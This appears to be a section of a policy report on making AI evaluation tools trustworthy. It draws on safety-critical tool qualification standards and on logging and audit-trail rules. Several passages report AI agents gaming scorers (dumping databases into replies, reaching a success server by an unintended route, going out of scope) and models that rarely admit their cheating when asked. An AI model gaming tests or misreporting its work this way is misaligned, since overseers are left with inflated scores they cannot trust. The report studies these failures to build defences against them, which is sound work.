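Test owners can also keep the test items secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, in which developers submit models for testing on data they have never seen. NIST hosts and scores the tests, and each published result will include the metric and a measure of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

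This kind of secrecy mainly protects against training on the test items. It does not stop an agent from tampering with a scorer it can access, and outsiders still have to rely on a trusted reviewer to check the items.

### Agents whose score is known in advance

An easy check is to run the whole test with an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. On the airline part of TAU-bench, the customer-service test, Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers in the test ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scorer counted these tasks as passed if the database was unchanged at the end, which it always is when the agent does nothing. An agent that does nothing would fail these tasks if the scorer also required it to tell the customer that the request was not allowed.

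An agent that prints everything it can find should also score zero. On the same airline tasks, such an agent could raise the false score to 40% by including the entire database in its reply, because the scorer only checked whether the right text appeared somewhere in the reply.

The checklist recommends a reference solver, a script that carries out the intended solution. It should pass every task, and running it would reveal tasks that nobody can solve. Such tasks lower the score, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks also make models more likely to break rules. In some runs of the AISI incident, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions, so this can't fully explain the incident.

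A do-nothing agent never touches the scorer, so its score of zero is not evidence that the scorer is safe from tampering. To test that, the developer needs a trial like the Berkeley one, with a capable agent told to find shortcuts and a sandbox strong enough to contain it. Odd patterns in ordinary trial runs can also reveal weaknesses. When Zhu and colleagues revised CVE-Bench, they noticed that agents passed one kind of attack every time. The agents could reach the server that recorded success by an unintended route. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points, and all the revisions together cut the overestimate by 33 points.

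### Reading the logs for invalid passes

Some shortcuts will get past all these barriers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators have to study the logs because a pass or fail result doesn't show how the agent reached it. They say a well-built test wouldn't remove this need, because nobody can foresee every shortcut. They also reject the view that a success counts however the agent achieved it, because a test is supposed to predict performance elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist.

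The strongest objection is that long logs require judge models, which make errors and cost money. Kirgis and colleagues respond that spotting a specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs. This is plausible, but each evaluator still has to show that its own reviewer works.

Log analysis can also show that a score is too low. In the same TAU-bench airline test, Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

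*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure written by a group that includes staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. An evaluator defines the purpose, organises the logs, reads some of them, sharpens the question, builds a scanner (a program or judge model that looks for a pattern), validates it against human labels and then uses the results. The group suggests looking closely at successes that took suspiciously few steps and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

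In a worked example by Dubois and colleagues, the scanner looked for refusals in logs of hacking exercises. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of them. A judge model sorted 400 samples into four categories and got 99.0% right. That figure is weak evidence of how well a scanner would find cheating, which can be much subtler than a refusal. Dubois and colleagues also report that scanners sometimes start doing the task themselves, or describe things that are not in the log. Requiring a scanner to cite the relevant lines reduces such false claims.

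CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewer models and has people check the detections. Its reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution to compare with. Asking the tested model whether it cheated works badly. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

People should also read some passes that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a system passes 300 of 500 tasks, the scanner flags 24 of the passes, and people confirm that all 24 are invalid. They then read 60 of the other 276, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. They can say with 95% confidence that at most 11 of the 276 are invalid, so the score could still be up to 2.2 percentage points too high.

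### How to count an invalid pass

An evaluator can count invalid passes as failures, leave them out of the score, or still count them as passes. The table shows the three resulting scores if 30 of the 300 passes are invalid, beside a real case. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time.

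| Treatment of invalid passes | Score in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 270/500 = 54% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 270/470 = 57.4% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 300/500 = 60% | Over 270 hours |

Leaving out invalid passes amounts to assuming that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That is probably too generous, because agents have more reason to look for shortcuts on tasks they find hard. When METR left them out, it also lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR usually counts invalid passes as failures, which may be too harsh, since the agent might have solved some of the tasks honestly. This method still produces the better main figure, because it gives the agent no credit for work it didn't do.

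A rule is fair only if the agent could have known it. CAISI found that its instructions for CVE-Bench forbade looking up any additional details, even though it considered reading the program's source code legitimate. It rewrote the instructions to list only the rules it meant to enforce. If a prompt was ambiguous, the evaluator should correct it and rerun the task instead of recording a failure.

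A report should give the number of logs reviewed, how the evaluator reviewed them, the reviewer's known error rates, the number of attempted and successful cheats, and the score under all three treatments. METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. When the scores differ that much between treatments, a standard should not allow a tool to report only one of them.

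## How do aviation, car and industrial safety standards qualify software tools?

Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial machinery also use software to test software. Their standards set out how much evidence an engineer needs before relying on such a tool, based on how much harm an error in the tool could cause and whether something else would catch it. A test program for a brake controller therefore needs more evidence than a spelling checker for a manual, but less if somebody also tests the brakes on a track.

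The rules in these standards apply to an AI evaluation tool only if the system it tests goes into an aircraft, a car or an industrial plant. The committees that wrote them did not have such tools in mind, but other AI developers can use the rules as a model.

### Aviation

Aircraft software developers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 document from the US organisation RTCA, and its companion on tools, DO-330. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts them as one way, but not the only way, to meet its airworthiness rules.

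Many tools need no qualification. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from a user group for these documents called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a tool needs qualification only when it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, usually needs no qualification because engineers test the resulting program anyway. *Airborne software tool qualification analysis and application based on DO-330* (Zhou, Chen and Zhang, 2023) cites a similar rule from an FAA order, under which a tool needs qualification if its result is the only evidence that the developer has met an objective.

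How strict the qualification is depends partly on the software level, which reflects the worst that a failure could do to the aircraft. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones and D for minor ones. It also depends on what the tool does. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, sets out the three criteria in DO-178C:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could put an error into it. The usual example is a program that writes source code from a design model.
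- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing a different check, or a development step that could affect the software.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the developer relies on it only for the check it performs. An example is a program that compares source code with a set of coding rules.

The software level and the criterion together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

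| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool has to meet 76 objectives at the strictest level, TQL-1, and 14 at the least strict, TQL-5, and most tools are TQL-5. A test tool has to meet relatively few objectives even at software level A, because it can miss a fault in the aircraft's software but can't introduce one.

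TQL-5 requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. Instead, according to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), the user must write down what the project needs from the tool, install it in the environment where it will work, and test it against those needs. The user must also check whether the written needs are complete enough to support the project's reliance on the tool, record its version, and work out whether any known problem matters for this use.

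An AI evaluator could do all of this with an open-source harness, and would find the last step easier than many aviation firms do because the bug reports are public. Most of the testing would be known-answer tests on the whole chain. Writing the requirements is probably harder, because metric specifications often omit cases such as lost connections and empty replies.

**When a test result replaces another check.** AI developers can learn the most from criterion 2. The same tool can fall under criterion 3 in one project and criterion 2 in another, depending only on whether the developer drops other work because of its results. According to Pothon, this matters because DO-178C relies on a series of checks, each of which may catch what the others missed, and a developer who claims criterion 2 removes one of them.

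Suppose an AI company uses an evaluation tool to find out whether a new model will help people make dangerous pathogens. Biologists also try to get such help from the model by hand. If the tool misses 10% of the dangerous behaviours and the biologists independently miss 20%, only 2% get past both. If the company sees a good score and sends the biologists home, 10% get through. To make up for their absence, the tool's own miss rate would have to fall to 2%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 150 dangerous answers without a miss, whereas about 30 are enough to show a miss rate below 10%. (If the tool and the biologists tend to overlook the same things, the biologists were adding less and the company loses less.)

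Cancelling the manual tests is the clearest AI counterpart of criterion 2. Other examples would be shortening a trial with a small group of users because the model scored well, or leaving out a filter for dangerous requests because the model refused them in testing.

At software levels A and B, criterion 2 raises the tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4. The tool's requirements then have to describe everything it does, with more detail about its architecture, and someone has to verify that the tool meets them. According to the FAA, a developer who updates older software to DO-178C can keep a test tool's existing qualification where TQL-5 is enough, but should requalify the tool where the level is TQL-4.

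A developer without the documents for TQL-4 can still use the tool. Pothon explains that the developer may qualify it at TQL-5 instead, but must then keep the other check. A similar rule seems fair for AI companies, which could use scores from a poorly documented harness but not as a reason to drop other checks.

DO-330 also lets a developer build trust in a tool over time. The developer can start with TQL-5, keep all the other checks running and record what those checks find. If they never find anything that the tool missed, this record can support a move to criterion 2. An AI company could keep the same kind of record over several model releases, but it would be weaker evidence than in aviation because each new model may fail in ways that the old ones did not. It would also be very weak evidence if the models tested had no dangerous behaviour to find.

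### Cars

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for car electronics, and clause 11 of its part 8 covers tools. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) explains how an engineer classifies a tool. Bagnara is a professor at the University of Parma and technical head of a company that sells code-checking tools.

The engineer first determines the tool impact (TI), which is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 if it can do either. The engineer then rates tool error detection (TD), the confidence that a malfunction of the tool will be prevented or detected, as high (TD1), medium (TD2), or low or unknown (TD3). TI and TD together determine the tool confidence level (TCL), which is how much confidence in the tool is required.

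| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that tools at TCL1 need no qualification. This gives companies a reason to argue that their tools belong there. *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1*, from the same magazine, warns that the aim is a development process that catches tool errors, not TCL1 for every tool. A TCL3 tool is acceptable in such a process once it has been qualified.

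ISO 26262 doesn't automatically treat test tools more leniently, because missing an error and introducing one both count as TI2. The confidence level then depends on whether the rest of the process would catch the tool's mistakes. The pathogen test would be TCL1 if the biologists were very likely to notice whatever it missed. Without them it would be TCL3, unless some other check took their place. ISO 26262 has no separate criterion for dropping a check, but the classification has much the same effect. In Bagnara's example, a code checker faces stricter requirements if a developer uses it to justify cutting tests.

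The standard lists four qualification methods for tools at TCL2 and TCL3. The choice between them depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The TCL3 ratings below come from the standard's first edition, as reproduced by the inspection company TÜV SÜD. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended" and one means "recommended".

| Method for TCL3 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
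|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Evaluation of how the tool was developed | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validation of the tool by testing | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development of the tool under a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

The ratings for C and D are the same in the 2018 edition. When more is at stake, the standard recommends testing the tool itself over relying on its reputation. TÜV SÜD notes in its table that no safety standard fully fits tool development, so a tool maker who chooses the last method has to select the relevant requirements.

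Confidence from use can be weak evidence. The presentation *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), from the safety company UL Solutions, includes a sample safety document that justifies a compiler solely on the grounds that the industry thinks highly of it and the developers have used it successfully. AI evaluators could make the same case for LM Eval, which many of them use, but it has contained serious scoring bugs.

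Done properly, the method takes an enormous amount of use. EL-Sayed models the time to a software failure with the formula

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the average time between failures that the developer wants to demonstrate and t is the time the software has run without failing. For 95% confidence, t has to be about three times T, which is the rule behind the 300 faultless answers in the earlier discussion of scorers. If T is a million hours, the software has to run for three million hours without a failure. An evaluation tool with a new release every week would need nearly 18,000 copies running day and night to collect that many hours on one version. Somebody would also have to be checking the results, because a scoring error that nobody notices would count as faultless use.

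Besides a choice of method, ISO 26262 requires the user to record the tool's version, configuration, purpose and environment, and the highest ASIL it will serve, before the evaluation. The validation must take place in the user's own environment with the production configuration, and an independent party reviews the result. Bagnara concludes that nobody can certify a tool in general and that a seller's "certified" label is worthless without the full report. The seller can supply test material, but the user remains responsible. Buyers of AI evaluation tools would do well to be equally wary of "certified" labels that come without the full report.

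### Industrial safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. The 2010 edition of its part 3 has three classes for the tools engineers use while developing the software. EL-Sayed gives examples of each.

| Class | What the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing it produces contributes to the safety system's program or data | Text editor, configuration control tool |
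| T2 | It can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one | Test harness generator, test coverage tool |
| T3 | Its output contributes directly or indirectly to the program or its data | Optimising compiler |

The user must justify the choice of any tool, record which T2 and T3 tools helped make each product version, and qualify each new version of a tool. There must also be evidence that T3 tools conform to their specification or documentation. An AI evaluation tool used only for testing is T2, like the test harness generator in the table.

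EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because the requirements for T2 and T3 tools don't increase with the safety integrity level (SIL), the standard's measure of how much depends on the safety system. A second criticism is that a T1 tool needs no analysis of its errors, even if they turn out to matter. A tool's class also doesn't depend on whether anything else would catch a mistake, so the pathogen test is T2 with or without the biologists.

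The planned third edition is closer to the car industry's approach. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of part 3 that national committees voted on, adds a binding annex on confidence in support tools. IEC registered the final text in June 2026. The levels below come from EL-Sayed's 2024 account of the draft and may differ in the final text. Safety impact runs from 1 to 4. Detection is TD1 if errors would show up in the tool's direct input or output, TD2 if they would show up in data derived from these, and TD3 otherwise. Each cell gives the level of confidence that the tool needs, with 4 the strictest.

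| Safety impact | Can miss errors: TD1 | TD2 | TD3 | Can introduce errors: TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In this table, a test tool still needs a lower level than a code generator, but only slightly. With an impact of 4 and no other way to catch errors, the test tool needs level 3 and the code generator level 4. Having other checks makes a bigger difference, lowering the test tool's level from 3 to 1. At level 1, the draft highly recommends user documentation, a classification of the tool and a plan for using it. Evidence about the tool's own specification becomes highly recommended at level 3, and evidence about its architecture and the testing of its modules at level 4.

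### One evaluation tool, three uses

A single evaluation tool can fall at almost any level of these schemes. The table shows the pathogen test again, assuming that a wrong result could have the worst kind of consequence.

| How the company uses the tool | Aviation | Cars | Industry (2010 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one check, while biologists also test the model | TQL-5 | TCL1 or TCL2 | T2 |
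| As a reason to drop the biologists' tests | TQL-4 | TCL3 | T2 |
| As the source of rewards in training | TQL-1 | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later tests | T3 |

The last row is an exception to the rule that test tools can't put faults into the product. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that a scorer accepts. If the scorer accepts wrong answers, the model learns to give them. The HumanEval harness that never ran its checking function rewarded wrong answers in this way. The T3 definition fits this case better than DO-178C's wording, because it includes indirect contributions to the program's data, and a model's internal numbers are data. DO-178C's wording doesn't quite fit, because a reward isn't literally part of the finished software.

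Some cases fall in between, as when a company trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. The tool doesn't alter any version, but its scores determine which one is released. If its errors favour a certain kind of bad answer, the company will tend to pick the version that gives the most answers of that kind. None of the three schemes has a class for this use. It would be safest to treat such a tool like one that supplies rewards, at least if the company picks from many versions.

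The schemes therefore all classify a tool by how it is used rather than by the software itself, a rule that is easy to transfer to AI evaluation. The maker of an evaluation harness can't know whether a customer will use it to form a first impression of a model or to decide on its release. DO-330 accordingly divides the work between maker and user. Pothon explains that the maker of a commercial tool can write general requirements and test the tool against them, while the user adds the project's own requirements and limits and validates the tool for that project. The makers of Inspect or Moonshot could publish the general requirements and tests once, and every evaluator could build on them.

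DO-330 is even open to adoption outside aviation. Another field has to declare that the document applies, write its own criteria and decide which level each of them requires, and the objectives for each level then carry over. (A graded scheme for AI tools would need such criteria in any case.)

### Where the comparison strains

All three standards tie qualification to a particular version and use of a tool. Bagnara uses the programming language C to show how narrow a version can be. The 1999 C standard leaves 112 points for each compiler to decide, and with at least two choices for each, there are more than 2^112 possible versions of the language. Changing a single compiler option can make a checking tool analyse the wrong code. In AI evaluation, changing a prompt template or a judge's instructions can change a score just as easily.

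Aviation has a procedure for changes that takes less work than qualifying the tool from scratch. If only the environment changes, such as the workstation, the user analyses the effect and repeats the affected tests. If the tool itself changes, the user has to analyse what needs verifying again. This can work for software that changes weekly if the tests run automatically. According to Bagnara, a good qualification kit contains thousands of tests for a code checker, or tens of thousands for a compiler, and cuts the effort by a factor of ten to a hundred. His company sells such tools, so he may overstate the factor, but running a stored set of tests at every release takes little effort. An evaluator can also keep one qualified version unchanged for scores that matter and experiment with newer versions elsewhere.

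Hosted judge models are more of a problem, since the provider can change one without the evaluator doing anything. DO-330 has rules for external components, meaning software that a tool calls but that its developer did not write. It requires a review of how the tool connects to them only at TQL-1 and TQL-2, and a check that tests exercise each of their functions only at TQL-1. In aviation, these components are things like file-handling routines, which seldom cause trouble. In an AI evaluation tool, the external component may determine every mark, so a standard would need to cover it at all levels.

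The schemes treat a software fault as systematic, meaning that it comes from a mistake made during development and will recur under the same conditions. This is why, according to EL-Sayed, engineers calculate failure rates for hardware but judge software qualitatively, by how well people specified, built and checked it. Most of an AI evaluation tool can be treated the same way, because the code that loads items, sends prompts, counts marks and writes logs either follows its specification or doesn't.

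Qualification schemes for ordinary tools fit a judge model badly, because its verdicts can vary and a single wrong verdict doesn't show that the model is defective. Its requirements would have to be stated as error rates with a confidence interval, which these schemes don't provide for.

These standards deal mainly with tools that malfunction, rather than with deliberate attacks. The new part 2 of IEC 61508 sets no requirements for malicious action, except in the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to separate security standards (IEC, 2026). For cars, ISO 26262 similarly covers malfunctions, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers security.

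The division suits AI evaluation poorly because the system being tested may interfere with the test. Unlike a flight controller, an AI agent may look for the file with the expected results. A harness could meet all 14 objectives of TQL-5 and still let an agent overwrite its test files, unless the user had specified that it must not. DO-330's "protection" comes closest to what is needed. It is a mechanism that keeps one function of a tool from harming another, and Pothon says it should include showing that one tool can't modify another's output. Protection is meant to address accidental interference, so an AI standard would have to add trials with a capable agent that is trying to cheat.

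### Tools that contain machine learning

Proposals for qualifying such tools mostly borrow from work on machine learning inside the product. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) propose fitting machine learning into the existing car standard, including the part on tools. Developers would add matters such as training data and performance measures to some of the documents the standard already requires. Radlak and colleagues argue that a separate standard would take a lot of time and negotiation and might contradict the ones engineers already use.

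The main objection is that the old methods assume a specification that machine learning often lacks. Radlak and colleagues list missing design specifications, instability and lack of transparency among the reasons existing checks can't be applied directly. They cite work arguing that rules can define a category such as "pedestrian" only in part, and that the rest has to come from examples. "A correct answer" in a free-text test is a similar category. They also cite a study that found about 70% of ISO 26262's techniques for small software units usable or adaptable for machine learning, but note that it didn't measure how well those techniques catch the new kinds of fault. Their own proposal doesn't specify what performance would be good enough, which a judge model's user needs to know.

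IEC 61508 has been more restrictive. Radlak and colleagues report that it recommends against using AI algorithms in safety systems. The third edition appears to be less restrictive. Its draft scope, published by the British standards body BSI in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, distinguishes three classes of software technology in connection with AI and refers to two other ISO/IEC documents for the details.

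Another approach is to leave the complicated tool unqualified and qualify a simple program that checks its output. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) studied this for NASA in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, using the example of a model checker, a program that works out mathematically whether a design can ever break a rule. The model checker can write down its proof, and a much simpler independent program can check each step. If the checking program is qualified, it doesn't matter how the model checker found the proof. This approach works for AI when a simple program can check the answer, as with a formal proof. It is little help with a judge model that grades politeness or medical advice, because nobody has a simple program that can tell whether the verdict is right.

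A developer can also check one tool against another. Pothon's 2015 paper discusses generating the same aircraft code with two separate programs and comparing the results with a third. At software level A, a single generator would need TQL-1. With two generators, the one whose code goes into the aircraft needs no qualification, and the other generator and the comparison program together need only TQL-5, as long as the developer claims only certain checks of the source code.

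This depends on the two generators not making the same mistakes. They can't share code libraries, and even using the same programming language may disqualify them. Pothon wrote the paper as a personal view after the user group for DO-178C failed to agree on the subject. Two judge models would have trouble meeting these conditions because companies train them on much of the same text. Agreement between them is some evidence that a judgment is correct, but before relying on it, an evaluator would have to measure how often both are wrong about the same answer.

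The railway standard EN 50128, as quoted by Bagnara, has a more modest rule. When a tool replaces manual work, its user can check the output with the same steps they would use if a person had done the work. An organisation that would have a second expert review a sample of a human grader's marks can do the same with a judge model's marks. It can also use the sample to measure the judge model's error rates, which the older schemes don't call for.

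## What must laboratories, medical manufacturers and makers of measuring instruments show about their software?

A blood-test report, a factory's sterilisation record and the reading on a petrol pump are evidence that other people act on. Software produces or stores much of this evidence, and the people who run the software may gain from a particular result. The rules for laboratories, medical manufacturers and measuring instruments therefore cover altered and missing records as well as wrong calculations. This makes them a closer model for AI evaluation than the qualification levels for engineering tools, which mostly address honest mistakes.

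### Laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test products or calibrate instruments. Clause 7.11 of the current edition, ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), covers every system that a laboratory uses to collect, process, record, report, store or retrieve data, and an AI evaluation tool does all of these.

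The laboratory must validate such a system, including the interfaces within it, before introducing it, according to *7.11 Control of Data and Information Management*, an online summary of the clause. The laboratory must do this even if somebody else wrote the software. An AI evaluator could meet this requirement by running known-answer tests on the whole chain in its own set-up.

The rest of the clause applies once the system is in use:

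- Someone with authority must approve every change, and the laboratory must document and validate it before it takes effect. This includes changes to the configuration, so a new prompt template would count.
- The laboratory must protect the system from unauthorised access and safeguard it against tampering and loss.
- It must record system failures, along with what it did at once and how it corrected the cause.
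- If an outside provider runs the system, the laboratory must ensure that the provider meets the same requirements.
- It must check calculations and data transfers in a systematic way.

An AI evaluator would find the rule on outside providers the hardest to meet, because the provider of a hosted judge model is unlikely to let a small customer inspect its controls. The evaluator would need a contract that fixes the model version, or a judge model it can run itself.

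Clause 7.5 requires technical records detailed enough to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. The laboratory must record observations when it makes them and note who did the work and who checked it. If someone amends a record, the laboratory must keep both versions and note the date, the person responsible and what changed. A laboratory that used Inspect's option to overwrite old scores would therefore have to keep a copy of the original log.

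A laboratory must also keep checking its results after the first validation. EDQM's *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, guidance for European medicines laboratories, explains that they must record the data from these checks so that trends are visible, and use statistics where practical. An AI evaluator could run its judge model on the fixed reference cases every week, not just after a known change, and plot the scores.

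The standard is much less specific about how to do this. Salingros (2024), in *Guidelines for the management of digitalised systems in laboratories*, written for the European laboratory federation EUROLAB, notes that few of the standard's requirements mention computers explicitly, which can make it hard to see how to meet them. Salingros adds that following ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, helps but is probably not enough. General wording has kept the laboratory standard usable for very different kinds of laboratory, but two inspectors could accept very different protections as "safeguarded against tampering". A standard for AI tools could avoid this by specifying how inspectors should test the protections.

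A note in clause 7.11 lets laboratories treat commercial off-the-shelf software as sufficiently validated if it is in general use and they use it only within its designed range of uses. Datamine, which sells laboratory software, tells customers they must still validate their own configuration.

This exemption is a poor fit for open-source AI evaluation tools. It makes sense for a spreadsheet's addition function, because millions of people use it and many of them would notice a wrong total. Few users of an evaluation tool know what the score should be, so general use is weak evidence that a scorer works, as LM Eval's bugs showed. The score also depends heavily on how each user configures the tool. An AI standard could keep the exemption for ordinary components such as the database, but require the evaluator to test anything that selects items, changes prompts, marks answers or combines marks.

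### Medicine

Title 21, Part 11 of the US federal regulations governs the electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to keep. The main safeguards are in eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (text in force on 5 June 2026). In a closed system, the people responsible for the records also control who has access.

Companies have to validate that these systems are accurate, perform consistently and can recognise invalid or altered records. Few AI evaluators test this last ability, although they can easily do so by changing one mark in a copy of a run log and checking whether the tool detects the change.

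Part 11 also requires an audit trail, a record of who changed what and when. The computer must generate and time-stamp the trail, which must record operators' actions independently. Changes must not obscure what was recorded before. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record it covers and let the FDA review and copy it. Inspect's own edit history would probably not meet these requirements unless the evaluator stored it where its staff couldn't edit it.

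Section 11.10 does not require the person making a change to give a reason. The reason matters in AI evaluation because a change made to correct a judge model's mistake can look the same in the log as one made to improve a disappointing score.

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends that medical device makers test the software they use in production or quality management in proportion to its risk. It does not cover the software inside the devices. The guidance is not binding. It came out on 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from September 2025.

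A manufacturer first writes down what each function of the software is for, then considers which failures are reasonably foreseeable, even if unlikely. If a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the function has a "high process risk" and needs more rigorous testing, usually with written test cases. The manufacturer may let testers explore other functions freely. In one example, testers try to break a training-records program by deleting its audit trail.

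As in the car standard, the rating depends on whether anything else would catch a mistake. In one of the FDA's examples, a program orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but high if the program does the checking as well.

The guidance also treats off-the-shelf software more carefully than the laboratory standard does. A manufacturer that only types temperature readings into a commercial spreadsheet may only need to assess the vendor and install the program properly. If it writes a formula in that spreadsheet to monitor whether the process is working, it may have to validate the formula. Under a similar approach, AI evaluators would rely on the maker's tests for a harness's file handling but test every custom scorer themselves.

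The ratings in the examples can't simply be applied to AI evaluation tools, however. In an example about data analysis software, the connections to databases have a high process risk but the charts and reports don't, because nobody uses those reports for quality decisions. People do base decisions on AI evaluation reports, so an error in a report could do as much damage as one in the data.

The documentation can be short. A sample record for a spreadsheet takes up less than a page and lists the version, the purpose, the risk, each test with its result, the tester's name and the date. In this example, the tester accidentally typed text into a field meant for numbers, which produced an error. The manufacturer restricted the field to numbers, repeated the test and recorded both attempts. An evaluator could easily write a record like this for every scorer.

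The main weakness is that manufacturers rate their own risks, which gives them a reason to rate a function too low. An inspector can challenge the rating later, but a company that evaluates its own AI model may never face an inspector. An AI standard would therefore do better to set the rating itself for the most serious uses.

### Legal measurement

Legal measurement covers instruments whose readings have legal force, such as petrol pumps, electricity meters, shop scales and taximeters. Most are used in trade, where the seller usually owns the instrument and profits if it reads too high. An AI company that tests its own model has a similar conflict of interest.

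OIML, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), known as D 31, to advise the committees that write its model regulations for particular instruments. In Europe, manufacturers and examiners use the *Software Guide* (2026), or Guide 7.2, from WELMEC, a cooperation of national measurement authorities. The 2026 version has a new structure, and examiners who have problems with it may use the 2025 version for 18 months. Both documents are advisory, but the European guide interprets binding EU law.

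**Identification.** Every part of the software needs a unique identifier, and any modification requires a new one. The instrument must be able to show the identifier while in service, so that an inspector can compare it with the one on its certificate. A version number is enough at normal risk. At raised risk, OIML suggests a checksum calculated from the program, which reveals a modification even if the version number hasn't changed. An AI evaluation tool should print such a checksum in every report, because anyone can edit a copy of an open-source program.

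The software in a measuring instrument that determines or protects the result is called "legally relevant". The manufacturer may separate it from other software, such as a shop's stock-keeping program, and then update the other software without a new inspection. The two parts may communicate only through an interface that accepts documented commands and rejects all others. If the manufacturer can't separate them, all the software counts as legally relevant.

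For an AI evaluation tool, the relevant part would include the item loader, prompt templates, connection to the tested system, scorer, aggregation code and log writer. Charts and search functions could stay outside. Separating the two parts would let developers improve the rest of the tool every week without repeating all the tests, but it would be difficult in tools where any add-on can change the data in memory. OIML's ban on hidden or undocumented functions in the relevant part would also be useful, because an undocumented setting can change a score without readers knowing that the setting exists.

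**Seals and event records.** A seal either prevents a change or makes it evident. An electronic seal can be a counter that goes up by one whenever somebody changes a protected setting. The inspector durably marks the starting value on the instrument. If that value is 17 and the display later shows 18, the seal is broken. An audit trail is more detailed and lists the time of each change, the setting, and its old and new values. The trail must be impossible to delete and must survive software updates.

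The counter works because its starting value is on the outside of the instrument, where the software can't change it. The owner of an ordinary computer can usually alter anything on it. When a general-purpose device such as a smartphone can't be fully secured, OIML suggests protecting the data instead, for example with digital signatures.

WELMEC lists 13 routes somebody could use to interfere fraudulently with an instrument, including its buttons, its start-up process, other programs on the same computer and data in transit. The manufacturer must show that the instrument is protected against every route that applies, either with a solution from an approved list or with its own risk assessment. Examiners then try some of the attacks. They may use a simple text editor on lower-risk instruments and sophisticated tools on higher-risk ones. They also try resending an old measurement to see whether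 the instrument accepts it as new.

An AI standard could adopt this method and add the tested system to the list of possible attackers. It could also copy the division of labour that WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) describes. The common guides deal only with protection, while expert groups for each kind of instrument handle most of the requirements for how it should work. One set of integrity rules could likewise cover every AI evaluation tool, with separate rules for multiple-choice scorers, judge models and tests of agents.

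**Loss of data.** If the law requires an instrument to store its data, the instrument must not measure while the storage is unavailable. In OIML's cloud-storage example, the instrument keeps new records in a local buffer while the connection is down and stops measuring when the buffer is full. Records have consecutive numbers, so a gap shows that one is missing. An AI evaluation tool could likewise refuse to start a run that it can't log, and number its runs so that a deleted one leaves a gap.

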